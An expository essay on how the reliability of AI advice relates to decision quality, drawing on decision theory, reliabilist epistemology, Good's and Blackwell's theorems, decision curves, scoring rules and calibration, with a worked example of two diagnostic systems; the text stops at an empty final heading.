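# How far the reliability of AI advice determines the quality of decisions

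## What is meant by a reliable process and a good decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise people on many decisions. A system may mark a suspicious spot on a scan, give a defendant a risk score, or tell a traveller whether a flight is likely to run late, and a person then decides what to do. Developers mostly describe such systems by how often they are right. Researchers in medicine, psychology, computer science and economics have also asked how much people's decisions improve when a system is right more often. A system can be right very often without changing what its users choose, and one that makes more errors can help them more. Explaining how this is possible requires a few definitions from decision theory and the philosophy of knowledge.

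### The path from evidence to outcome

Advice has to pass through several steps before it changes anything. Coiera's *Assessing Technology Success and Failure* describes these steps as an "information value chain" from a user's interaction with a technology to a real-world outcome. *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* (Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann, 2026) applies the chain to intensive care and describes several hypothetical tools that fail at different steps.

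The path starts with evidence, which the system turns into an output. This step goes wrong when the evidence leaves out something that matters. For example, a tool that recommends ventilator settings may have no data on how much risk the treating team will accept. The user then has to read the output and may misread or dismiss it, as staff might with a tool that flags misplaced breathing tubes they would have spotted on the X-ray anyway. Next the user has to act, and there may be nothing useful to do. Vinnakota and colleagues describe a nearly perfect alert that a patient will need a breathing tube within 48 hours. The patient looks well, staff already take vital signs every hour, and nobody has clinical grounds for stepping up treatment yet. Finally, the action has to produce an outcome, and a team that acts on a correct warning may still carry out the treatment badly or have bad luck.

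*The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a systematic review, notes that passage from one stage to the next is not guaranteed and that its probability varies with the context and the system. As a made-up example, if each of the four steps goes right in 80% of the cases that reach it, about 41% of cases get all the way through. If the AI system were perfect, so that the first step never failed, the figure would rise only to 51%. Real steps are not this independent (a user may look harder at an output that seems odd), but the example shows why a large gain in accuracy can shrink to a small gain by the end of the path.

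### Decisions and their outcomes

A decision problem consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, and a payoff for each action in each state. For a doctor with one patient, the states might be "ill" and "healthy", and the actions "treat" and "don't treat". There would then be four payoffs, one for each combination of state and action.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, add the information that the decision-maker sees. They call this the signal, $v$, and they assume a joint probability distribution $\pi(v,\theta)$ that says how often each signal occurs together with each state $\theta$. An ideal decision-maker who sees $v$ works out the probability of each state by Bayes' rule,

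$$q(\theta) = \frac{\pi(v,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi(v,\theta')}$$

and then picks the action $a$ with the highest expected payoff, $\sum_\theta q(\theta)\,S(a,\theta)$, where $S$ is the payoff. Decision quality is this expected payoff for the action a person actually takes, judged on what the person could know at the time. The outcome is what happens afterwards, and it depends on luck and on later steps as well as on the decision. In the example that Hullman and colleagues give, someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast has not chosen wrongly just because the day stays dry.

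This definition rules out a good deal of published work. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people had decided badly in some way, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information, in even one condition, for a best choice to exist. If participants aren't told how their answers will be scored, an answer marked wrong may be sensible for the problem as they understood it.

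A good decision can have a bad outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. If the 70 applies to survivors, the operation offers a 92% chance of an average 15 more years, or 13.8 expected years, compared with 10 without it. The decision to operate therefore looks sound even before counting the pain relief, though Baron and Hershey chose the 8% to make it feel difficult. They asked 20 students to rate the physician's decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). What the physician could have known was the same whether the patient lived or died, but the average rating was 0.85 when he lived and −0.05 when he died.

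The original experiment had only twenty students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the same effect when they repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Participants rated decisions that turned out well 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than decisions that turned out badly. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated the decisions that turned out well higher.

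Baron and Hershey used a card game for the reverse case, a poor decision that turns out well. A student chooses between an ordinary deck, half red and half black, and a "mystery" deck with unknown proportions. A red card wins $20. The student picks the mystery deck, draws red and wins. The card goes back, and the student switches to the ordinary deck and wins again. The switch was a mistake, because the first red card is evidence that the mystery deck has more red cards than black. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the chance of drawing red from it again is about two in three, which makes the draw worth roughly $13, compared with $10 for the ordinary deck. Yet of the 29 people who read this version, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and only one became less willing. In another version, the student drew black from the mystery deck, correctly switched to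 the ordinary deck and lost again. After reading it, 12 of 29 people became less willing and three became more willing.

Outcomes can still be useful evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that they can hint at what the decision-maker knew, if the person judging doesn't already know it, and that outcomes from many similar cases can correct the estimated probabilities. One death is almost no evidence about whether operating was a good choice, but two hundred deaths in a thousand operations would show that the 8% figure was wrong. This is why trials with many patients can use outcomes to judge decisions, while a reviewer of a single case mostly can't.

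### A reliable process and a correct answer

The same distinction between quality and luck applies one step earlier, to the system's output. The classic account of it is the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), which proposes that a belief is justified when the process that causes it is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Philosophers call this view process reliabilism. Someone who has a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing it's a goat than someone who glimpses it from far off, even if both are right, because distant glimpses mislead people more often.

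An AI system, like any process, can be reliable without being perfect, so it can produce a justified belief that is false, just as guesswork can produce a true one. Reliability is a property of types of process because, as Goldman notes, only a type can have a statistical property such as producing truth 80% of the time. A single diagnosis is either right or wrong, so a hospital can learn little about a system's reliability from one embarrassing error or one impressive catch.

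Goldman also saw that nobody can expect sound reasoning to produce true conclusions from false premises, so he judged reasoning by its "conditional reliability", meaning how often its conclusions are true when its inputs are true. A program that computes drug doses flawlessly is conditionally reliable, but if a nurse mistypes the patient's weight, the dose will probably still be wrong. A measure of an AI system's process reliability therefore has to include how the system gathers information as well as how it draws conclusions.

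Reliability may not be enough to justify a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) recounts Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks Norman isn't justified, and many readers agree. A person who follows an excellent AI system without any reason to think it excellent is in much the same position, and would have followed a bad system just as readily. Researchers who study decisions can leave open what justification is, as long as they separate a system's reliability from the user's grounds for trusting it, which they can do by varying one without the other in experiments.

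### Which class of cases

Reliability is a frequency within a class of cases, and every output belongs to many classes. Goldman himself raised the difficulty that a process described narrowly enough occurs only once, which makes it either completely reliable or completely unreliable. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, turned this difficulty into the best-known objection to his theory. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. Her belief comes from vision, but also from judging a tree by its leaf shape and from identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane. These types of process differ widely in reliability, and the theory must specify which one counts. Conee and Feldman require a principled rule that gives plausible verdicts without covertly relying on a judgement about the quality of the evidence. They consider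 the prospects for finding one "worse than bleak".

With AI advice, the problem is which of two accurate reliability figures to use. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. Fifty of the 1,000 are unusual, perhaps patients with a rare second illness, and the system is right in 30 of these and in 920 of the other 950. When it gives advice on a patient with the second illness, its reliability can be correctly stated as 95%, counting all cases, or as 60%, counting only patients with that illness.

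The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies that philosophers have offered. Erik Olsson suggests that ordinary people converge on a middling level of description, so if asked how Smith formed her belief, they would say "vision" and leave out the weather. Jack Lyons instead includes every psychological process involved and the conditions that affect it, such as the lighting. Lyons's approach seems better for someone who has to act. The formula from Hullman and colleagues in effect requires it, because it uses the probability among cases that look the same to the decision-maker in every respect. The 95% figure therefore doesn't help a doctor who can see the second illness in the notes.

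But narrow classes contain few cases. With only 50 cases, an observed 60% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, and a class defined by thirty features of a patient may contain no one else. Hullman and colleagues accept that nobody can convey the full distribution to participants when a model uses many features, so they settle for what an ideal reader could learn from a sample of examples. Somebody has to choose between a broad class, whose reliability can be estimated more precisely, and a narrow class that is more relevant to the case at hand, and no theorem determines which is right. Reliability also changes over time. Matthew Frise's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is weather forecasting, which is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago, and an AI system can change with a single software update. So a claim about a process's reliability means little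 without a stated class of cases.

### Two systems and a thousand patients

An example shows the difference between accuracy and usefulness. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and two AI systems flag the patients they classify as ill. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy patients not flagged. System A has 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity, while System B has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity.

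| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 60 | 90 |
| Ill patients missed | 40 | 10 |
| Healthy patients left unflagged | 882 | 765 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 18 | 135 |
| Total errors | 58 | 145 |
| Accuracy | 94.2% | 85.5% |

System A makes well under half as many errors as System B but misses four times as many ill patients. Its 94.2% accuracy mostly reflects its results for healthy people, who make up nine tenths of the group. Among ill patients, its accuracy is 60%. A system that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate, which is higher than System B's accuracy. It is still unclear which of the two systems leads to better decisions, because accuracy counts every error equally, and missing an illness may have very different consequences from treating a healthy person.

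Both systems answer only yes or no. Many others give a probability, and for these, calibration and discrimination also matter. A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the cases it gives a 70% probability turn out true. Discrimination is how well a system's scores separate true cases from non-cases, or its own right answers from its wrong ones. A system can have either property without the other. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, a system that gives every patient a 10% chance of illness is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the ill from the healthy. A system that gives every ill patient 2% and every healthy patient 1% separates them perfectly, but its probabilities are badly wrong.

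A user overrelies on AI by following advice that is wrong and underrelies by rejecting advice that is right. Both are easy to count, but Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the counts can mislead. Users can't see which advice is wrong, so somebody who prefers advice that is right 90% of the time to a hunch that is right 60% of the time will follow some bad advice without making a mistake. In experiments where people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, researchers who count errors often find that most of the loss came from following wrong advice. That seems to imply that people should have followed the AI less, even though their overall results suggest they should have followed it more. Guo and colleagues instead measure how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree, and compare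 that with how often an ideal decision-maker would. They then separate the payoff people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from the payoff they lose by following it in the wrong cases. The simple counts are still useful, provided nobody treats every instance of overreliance as a mistake.

Five kinds of evidence are relevant to how far the reliability of advice affects decisions. Mathematical theory can establish what a signal is worth to someone who uses it perfectly, and can construct situations in which better information does harm, but it can't establish how common those situations are. Tests of AI systems without users measure process reliability on the test cases. In controlled experiments, researchers can vary only the reliability of the advice and so identify its effect on people's choices, but the stakes are often low and the participants new to the task. Field trials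 study working professionals and sometimes measure real outcomes, but usually for one system in one setting. Observation of systems already in use covers the longest periods of ordinary practice, but makes it hardest to separate the effect of the advice from other influences.

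## What reliable information is worth to an ideal decision-maker

Whether System A or System B leads to better decisions depends on how much treatment helps ill patients and harms healthy ones. The simplest user to analyse is an ideal decision-maker who makes no mistakes, as described by Hullman and colleagues. No doctor works like this, but nobody who sees the same information can expect to do better, so the ideal user's payoff is an upper limit on what advice of a given reliability can achieve.

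### The value of a signal

The value of information is the gain in expected payoff from seeing a signal and using it as well as possible. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, define it by comparing two situations. Someone with no signal has to take whichever single action is best on average:

$$R(\emptyset)=\max_a \sum_v\sum_\theta \pi(v,\theta)\,S(a,\theta)$$

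Someone who sees the signal $V$ can choose a different action for each value $v$ that it might take:

$$R(V)=\sum_v \max_a \sum_\theta \pi(v,\theta)\,S(a,\theta)$$

The value of the signal is $R(V)-R(\emptyset)$.

In their example, the payoff is −100 for going without an umbrella in the rain, −50 for carrying one on a dry day, and 0 for the other two combinations. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Never carrying an umbrella gives an average daily payoff of −30 and always carrying one gives −35, so the best average without a forecast is −30. Someone who follows a forecast that is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry days gets wet on 6% of days and carries an umbrella needlessly on 14%, for an average of −13. The forecast is therefore worth 17 a day. A forecaster who says "dry" every day is right 70% of the time, but that forecast is worth nothing because following it still gives an average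 of −30.

The value of a signal also depends on what the user already knows. Guo and colleagues describe two random bits and a state that depends only on whether the bits differ. Either bit alone is worthless, but someone who already has one can learn the state exactly by seeing the other. They therefore measure a signal's "information gain", which is how much it would add for an ideal decision-maker who already knew what a person had decided. They applied this measure to an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. Of seven video features, a flickering face had the most unused value when people judged alone and the least when the AI did. Showing people the AI's predictions closed only part of that gap.

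### Good's proof

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts his example of betting on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact plus many others. If a probability is just a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, both numbers are correct, yet everyone would rather bet using the second.

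The statistician I. J. Good answered in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), that more evidence leads to better decisions on average. His proof compares the two formulas above. In the first, the agent adds up the payoffs across all values of the signal and then picks one action for all of them. In the second, the agent picks the best action for each value and then adds up the payoffs. An agent who sees the signal could still take the action chosen in the first formula every time and get exactly $R(\emptyset)$. Picking separately can only match or improve on this, so $R(V)\ge R(\emptyset)$. As Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

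The gain from a signal is positive if the signal might make the agent's original choice no longer the best one, and zero otherwise. An ideal user therefore gains nothing from a very reliable system whose outputs never change what they do.

Good noticed that he had shown gathering new evidence to be worthwhile, whereas Ayer had asked why people should use all the evidence they already have. He replied that consulting evidence already on record is itself an observation, so the proof covers it as long as looking takes almost no time, effort or money. Others had found similar proofs before him. Frank Ramsey wrote one in a note he never published, Janina Hosiasson published hers in 1931, and Leonard Savage included his in a 1954 book.

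True information can make a decision turn out worse. In an example from Pettigrew's *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024), you think it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy outside. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so you stay in. Then you learn, correctly, that it isn't raining. Going out now averages 10, so you go, and if it turns out to be windy you get 6 instead of 8. By finding out whether it is raining, you lose 2 on windy days, gain 6 on sunny days and change nothing on rainy days, which is an average gain of about 1.3. Good's theorem is about this average, so accurate advice can still make things worse in a single case.

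### Where the theorem fails

Good's proof assumes that the information is free and that learning it does not itself change the payoffs or the state of the world. The agent must have exact probabilities, be certain of updating them correctly, and then maximise expected payoff. The possible pieces of evidence must also form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in any possible situation, and the agent must learn that one.

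Cost is the easiest to deal with. Pettigrew subtracts it from the payoff, and it can differ from one state to another. The forecast worth 17 is not worth buying at 20. Even a perfect forecast would be worth only 30 in the umbrella problem, so no improvement in reliability could justify paying more than that. Time spent on one source could also go to another source or a different activity, and Pettigrew would compare all of these as alternatives.

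Attitudes to risk cause a deeper problem. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a decision theory in which a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, set out how it works. Rank the outcomes of an option from worst, $o_1$, to best, $o_n$, and calculate

$$U(o_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r(p_i)\,\big[U(o_i)-U(o_{i-1})\big]$$

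where $U$ is the payoff of an outcome, $p_i$ is the probability of getting $o_i$ or better, and $r$ describes the person's attitude to risk. If $r(p)=p$, this is the ordinary expected payoff. If $r(p)=p^2$, possible improvements on the worst outcome count for less.

Suppose a woman values money in proportion to its amount, but weights a probability $p$ of getting at least a given amount by $r(p)=p^2$. She holds one of 100 lottery tickets and can take a safe option that pays \$1,000 on any ticket, or a risky one that pays nothing on ticket 1, \$2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and \$1,000 on the rest. The risky option is worth $0.99^2\times1{,}000+0.10^2\times1{,}000=990.1$ to her, so she prefers the safe one. Someone then offers to tell her whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the risky option gives her a 10 in 11 chance of \$2,000, which she values at about 1,653, so she would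 switch to it. If it isn't, both options pay \$1,000. Finding out is therefore equivalent to taking the risky option, and she would pay up to \$9.90 to avoid it. Someone who maximised expected payoff would have taken the risky option from the start, because it averages \$1,090.

In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak attributes such cases to the risk that evidence will mislead, which the possible gains don't always outweigh. The example also assumes that the woman can't commit to a choice in advance. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that a person who could resolve to keep the safe option whatever she heard would lose nothing by listening.

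Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) when a rational agent would pay not to see free data. In one of their cases, the agent has a set of probabilities and can't choose between them. Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which Pettigrew uses, illustrates this. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You can bet on "yellow or black", which has a two-thirds probability of winning, or on "yellow or red", whose probability of winning could be as low as one third. A cautious rule is to pick the bet with the better worst case, which is "yellow or black". Suppose you first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the probability of black could be zero, while the probability of red is at least one third, so the same rule makes you switch to "yellow or red". Either way, looking first gives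 you the same result as "yellow or red", the bet you originally thought was worse.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, conclude that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories, though they add that much depends on how an agent should plan a sequence of choices. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that people with imprecise beliefs are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what they want to predict.

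In another case from Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, two numbers are each picked "at random" from all the whole numbers, so that every particular number has probability zero. By symmetry, the second is larger than the first with probability one half. But whatever the first number is, only finitely many numbers are smaller, so learning it makes you certain that the second is larger. You know beforehand that you'll then accept terrible odds on this, so you'd pay not to look. The case requires dropping one of the usual axioms of probability (countable additivity), and it can't arise with a finite list of patients and diagnoses.

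A more everyday failure comes from misunderstanding how a signal is produced. In Pettigrew's example, a handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre with equal probability. Its owner will tell you "rose or teal" if it's rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it's ochre. You can take a gamble that wins 3 if it's teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before you hear the answer, the gamble is worth −1/3 on average, so you would decline it. After either answer, teal seems to have a probability of one half, which would make the gamble worth +1/2, so you always accept and lose a third of a unit on average. Both answers are true, but you lose because you take them at face value. If you knew the owner's rule, you would know that "teal or ochre" always means ochre, accept only after the other answer, and gain a third of a unit on average. A person who knows what an AI system's output literally means, but not when the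 system gives it, is in a similar position.

Schwarz collects cases in which learning changes the thing you are choosing. Suppose you prefer a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense, and you can find out who the villain is before you pick. Finding out would spoil the novel, so it's better not to know. In another case, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes you would take if you had no information and has put \$1 in it. A friend offers you a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. If you don't read it, you get \$1. If you read it and follow it, you get 90 cents on average.

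I don't expect the lotteries and urns to matter much for a hospital that treats thousands of patients and cares about the total benefit.

Buchak's kind of caution is more relevant to a single patient facing one serious decision. The effort of getting information and the ability to use it correctly matter in every case, since reading an alert takes time and, as Campbell-Moore and Salow acknowledge, people may worry that they will misjudge what they learn.

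### The action threshold

How sure does a doctor have to be before treating? Let $b$ be the benefit of treating a patient who is ill and $c$ the cost of treating one who is healthy, each compared with not treating. If the probability of illness is $p$, treating gains $pb-(1-p)c$ on average. This is positive when

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which acting has a higher expected payoff than not acting. In the umbrella problem the benefit is 100 and the cost is 50, so the threshold is one third, and someone who puts the chance of rain at 30% leaves the umbrella at home.

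Of the same thousand patients, 100 are ill. Suppose that treating an ill patient gains 9 and treating a healthy one loses 1, so treatment is worthwhile when the probability of illness is above 10%. System A flags 60 ill patients and 18 healthy ones, so following it yields $60\times9-18=522$. System B flags 90 ill patients and 135 healthy ones, which yields $90\times9-135=675$. System B is worth more even though it makes two and a half times as many errors (145 compared with 58).

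If the benefit and the cost are both 1, the threshold is 50%. Following System A now yields $60-18=42$ and following System B yields $90-135=-45$. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because an ideal user would ignore System B's flags, treat nobody and get 0. Only 40% of the patients it flags are ill, which is below the threshold. A user loses 45 by treating every patient System B flags without considering how likely those patients are to be ill.

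If the cost stays at 1 and the benefit is $b$, the ranking flips where the two systems yield the same, at $60b-18=90b-135$. This gives $b=3.9$ and a threshold of about 20%.

| Benefit (cost = 1) | Action threshold | Treat everyone | Follow A | Follow B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −800 | 42 | −45 |
| 3.9 | 20.4% | −510 | 216 | 216 |
| 9 | 10% | 0 | 522 | 675 |
| 99 | 1% | 9,000 | 5,922 | 8,775 |

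The last row shows another reason a good system can be worthless. Of the patients System A leaves unflagged, 4.3% are ill, and for System B the figure is 1.3%. Both are above the 1% threshold, so an ideal user treats every patient, flagged or not. System A can improve an ideal user's decisions only when the threshold is between 4.3% and 77%, and System B only when it is between 1.3% and 40%.

The table also shows how accuracy relates to payoff. When the benefit and cost are equal, the payoff from following a system is the number of ill patients minus the number of errors, which is $100-58=42$ for System A and $100-145=-45$ for System B. Ranking systems by accuracy therefore gives the same order as ranking them by payoff for someone who follows every flag and has a threshold of 50%. When the treatment is mild and the illness is serious, few medical decisions have a threshold that high.

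### When one signal beats another for every decision

The ranking of A and B depends on the payoffs, but some signals are at least as good as others whatever the payoffs are. Hosiasson proved a simple case. In Pettigrew's illustration, learning the temperatures in both Baltimore and Boston is never worth less than learning the temperature in Baltimore alone, if both cost the same. The mathematician David Blackwell later extended this to noisy signals in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). Paxton (2026) calls the result the informativeness theorem in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*.

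The theorem relies on the idea of a garbled signal. Suppose a clerk receives a signal $V$ and passes on a message $W$, perhaps with the help of dice, but knows nothing else about the true state. Then $W$ is a garbling of $V$. In symbols, there are probabilities $M(w\mid v)$, the same in every state, such that

$$P(w\mid\theta)=\sum_v M(w\mid v)\,P(v\mid\theta)$$

for every message $w$ and state $\theta$. Blackwell proved that

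$$R(V)\ge R(W)\ \text{ for every decision problem}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad W \text{ is a garbling of } V$$

If $W$ is a garbling of $V$, someone who has $V$ can roll the clerk's dice themselves and so do anything that a person with $W$ can do. Surprisingly, if $W$ is not a garbling of $V$, then $W$ is worth more than $V$ for at least one decision.

Neither system is a garbling of the other. To turn System A into System B, a clerk would have to raise sensitivity from 60% to 90%. The clerk can't tell which unflagged patients are ill, so the only way is to keep every flag and add flags to a random 75% of the other patients. That would flag about 76% of healthy patients, compared with System B's 15%. To turn System B into System A, a clerk could lower sensitivity to 60% by deleting a random third of the flags, but 10% of healthy patients would still be flagged, compared with System A's 2%.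 Each system is therefore better for some decisions, and no further testing of these two systems could produce a ranking that holds for everybody.

In the second attempt, the clerk deletes a third of System B's flags at random, which leaves 60 ill patients and 90 healthy ones flagged. Errors fall from 145 to 130, so accuracy rises from 85.5% to 87%, even though the clerk has only destroyed information. By Blackwell's theorem, no ideal user could gain from this. If acting on a flag brings a benefit of 9 for an ill patient and a loss of 1 for a healthy one, the payoff from following the flags falls from 675 to 450.

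If a new version of a system has higher sensitivity and specificity than an old version that was better than guesswork, the old version is a garbling of the new one, so the new one is at least as good for every decision. It may be no better for a particular decision, as with the 1% threshold. The theorem assumes ideal users, so it doesn't guarantee that the new version is at least as good for people who combine information badly or stop looking for more once they have advice.

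### Net benefit and decision curves

Most pairs of systems are like A and B, so in practice someone has to compare them at particular thresholds. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a way of doing this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), which needs only the data used to test the systems. If $n$ is the number of patients and $t$ is the action threshold, the net benefit of a system is

$$\frac{\text{ill patients treated}}{n}-\frac{\text{healthy patients treated}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

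The last factor converts harm into the same units as benefit. A doctor with a threshold of 10% is willing to treat nine healthy patients to reach one ill patient, so the harm of treating a healthy patient counts as a ninth of the benefit of treating an ill one.

At that threshold, the net benefit is 0.058 for System A and 0.075 for System B. Using System B is therefore as good as finding 75 ill patients in every thousand without treating anyone unnecessarily. Multiplying the two net benefits by 9,000 gives the payoffs of 522 and 675. At a threshold of 50%, the net benefit is 0.042 for System A and −0.045 for System B.

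A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with two more lines for treating everyone and treating no one. A reader can see which line is highest across the range of thresholds that reasonable doctors and patients might have. If one system's line is highest over the whole range, people can choose that system without agreeing on the exact payoffs. The curves for Systems A and B cross at about 20%, so people with thresholds below that point should want a different system from people with thresholds above it.

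Unlike the value of free information to an ideal user, net benefit can be negative, because it measures what happens when people act on the output as given. For systems that give probabilities, acting on the output means treating everyone whose stated probability exceeds the threshold, so poor calibration can also lower net benefit.

### Averaging over thresholds

Developers often want a single score for a system that many people will use for different purposes. For systems that state probabilities, the usual choice is a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they state the probability they believe. The best known is the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Guo and colleagues used one minus this quantity as the payoff in their deepfake analysis,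 where participants only had to state how likely each video was to be fake.

Schervish proved in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) that a proper score for a yes-or-no event is, under mild conditions, a weighted average of the losses that people with different thresholds would suffer by acting on the forecast. The Brier score shows how this works. Scale the payoffs so that benefit and cost add up to 1. Someone with threshold $t$ then loses $t$ by acting when nothing is wrong and $1-t$ by failing to act when something is. If the event happens, the people who fail to act are those with thresholds above $p$, and their losses add up to

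$$\int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt=\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}$$

If the event doesn't happen, users with thresholds below $p$ act needlessly, and their losses add up to $p^2/2$. Doubling these losses gives the Brier score, which is the right measure for users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Other proper scores correspond to crowds with other mixes of thresholds. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, gives each threshold a weight of $1/[t(1-t)]$ and so counts very low and very high thresholds much more heavily. The choice of score changes which of Systems A and B ranks higher. Suppose each system reports the true frequency of illness in each group, so that System A gives 77% for flagged patients and 4.3% for the rest, while System B gives 40% and 1.3%. System A has the better Brier score, 0.052 compared with 0.064, but System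 B has the slightly better logarithmic score, 0.205 compared with 0.207. Both scores are proper and both systems are perfectly calibrated, but the rankings differ because System B is better at low thresholds, which the logarithmic score weights more heavily. A doctor with a threshold of 10% who chose by Brier score would pick System A, even though System B is better at that threshold.

Another drawback of accuracy is that it depends on how common the illness is. If 500 of the thousand patients were ill instead of 100, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, System A's accuracy would fall from 94.2% to 79%, while System B's would rise from 85.5% to 87.5%. Their payoffs would be equal at a benefit of about 0.43 times the cost, instead of 3.9 times. A buyer can calculate all of this from each system's sensitivity and specificity, the share of patients who are ill and the relevant threshold,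 but can't calculate any of it from accuracy alone.

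## What calibrated probabilities guarantee, and what they do not

The ideal decision-maker in Good's theorem knows how often each output occurs with each state of the world. Someone who reads that a patient has a 30% chance of being ill usually knows only that number. If the system is perfectly calibrated, the number is all they need to use its predictions as well as anyone could. But even perfectly calibrated predictions may contain little or no information.

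### Why users can take calibrated predictions at face value

If predictions are perfectly calibrated, a share $v$ of the patients given any probability $v$ of illness are ill. A user who takes these predictions at face value treats $v$ as the true probability and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove that no other rule for choosing actions from these predictions, such as first subtracting ten percentage points from each, has a higher average payoff, whatever the actions and payoffs are.

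To see why, take all the patients who get a prediction of 30%. A rule that uses only the prediction has to choose the same action for all of them. Because the system is calibrated, 30% of them are ill, so the average payoff of an action $a$ in this group is

$$0.3\,S(a,1)+0.7\,S(a,0)$$

This is what the face-value user maximised when choosing an action, so no other action does better in this group. The same holds for every other prediction. The overall payoff is an average over these groups, so no other rule can do better overall.

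Conversely, if taking predictions at face value is the best rule for every decision problem, the system must be perfectly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu prove this with a problem in which the user names a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and receives a payoff of $1-(a-y)^2$. A user who takes the prediction $v$ at face value names $v$. If the true frequency among patients with that prediction is $\hat v$, naming $\hat v$ instead would raise the average payoff by $(v-\hat v)^2$. Taking predictions at face value is therefore the best rule only if $v$ and $\hat v$ are equal for every prediction.

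*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee "no regrets" and pairs it with another, "no surprises", which means that users get the average payoff they expect. Suppose a doctor gains 9 by treating an ill patient and loses 1 by treating a healthy one. The doctor expects an average of $0.3\times9-0.7\times1=2$ from treating patients given a 30% probability of illness, and with a calibrated system that is the average the doctor gets. This is useful to a hospital that never learns what happened to many of its patients. Calibration also prevents the kind of loss in Pettigrew's handkerchief example, where the listener lost money by taking true statements at face value. Both guarantees assume that users take the probabilities at face value, which real people may not do.

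### A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing

The proof above also covers a forecaster who says "10%" about every patient when 10% of them are ill. All the patients then fall into one group, so the face-value user takes the same action for everybody, which is the action they would have chosen knowing only how common the illness is. The forecaster's information therefore has no value at any threshold.

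Systems A and B are also perfectly calibrated when they report the true frequencies for flagged and unflagged patients. With a benefit of 9 and a cost of 1, they yielded 522 and 675, while the forecaster who always says 10% yields 0. The guarantee holds in all three cases because it concerns only how to use a given set of predictions, not which set to use.

Two calibrated forecasters can also disagree. Gopalan and Hu point out that one may give a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and the other 30%. Each groups tomorrow with a different set of past days, and each can be right about how often it rained on the days in its own set.

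A forecaster can even become calibrated without knowing anything about the weather, so a long record of good calibration is weak evidence of knowledge. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a game that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra studied in 1998. Each day a forecaster states a probability of rain, and an opponent who knows the forecaster's method decides whether it rains. If the method has no randomness, the opponent can make it dry whenever the forecast is above 50% and wet otherwise, so the forecasts are off by at least 50 percentage points on average. But Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who picks partly at random, using only the record of past days, can bring the calibration error as close to zero as they like over a long enough run.

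### Measuring the error and its cost

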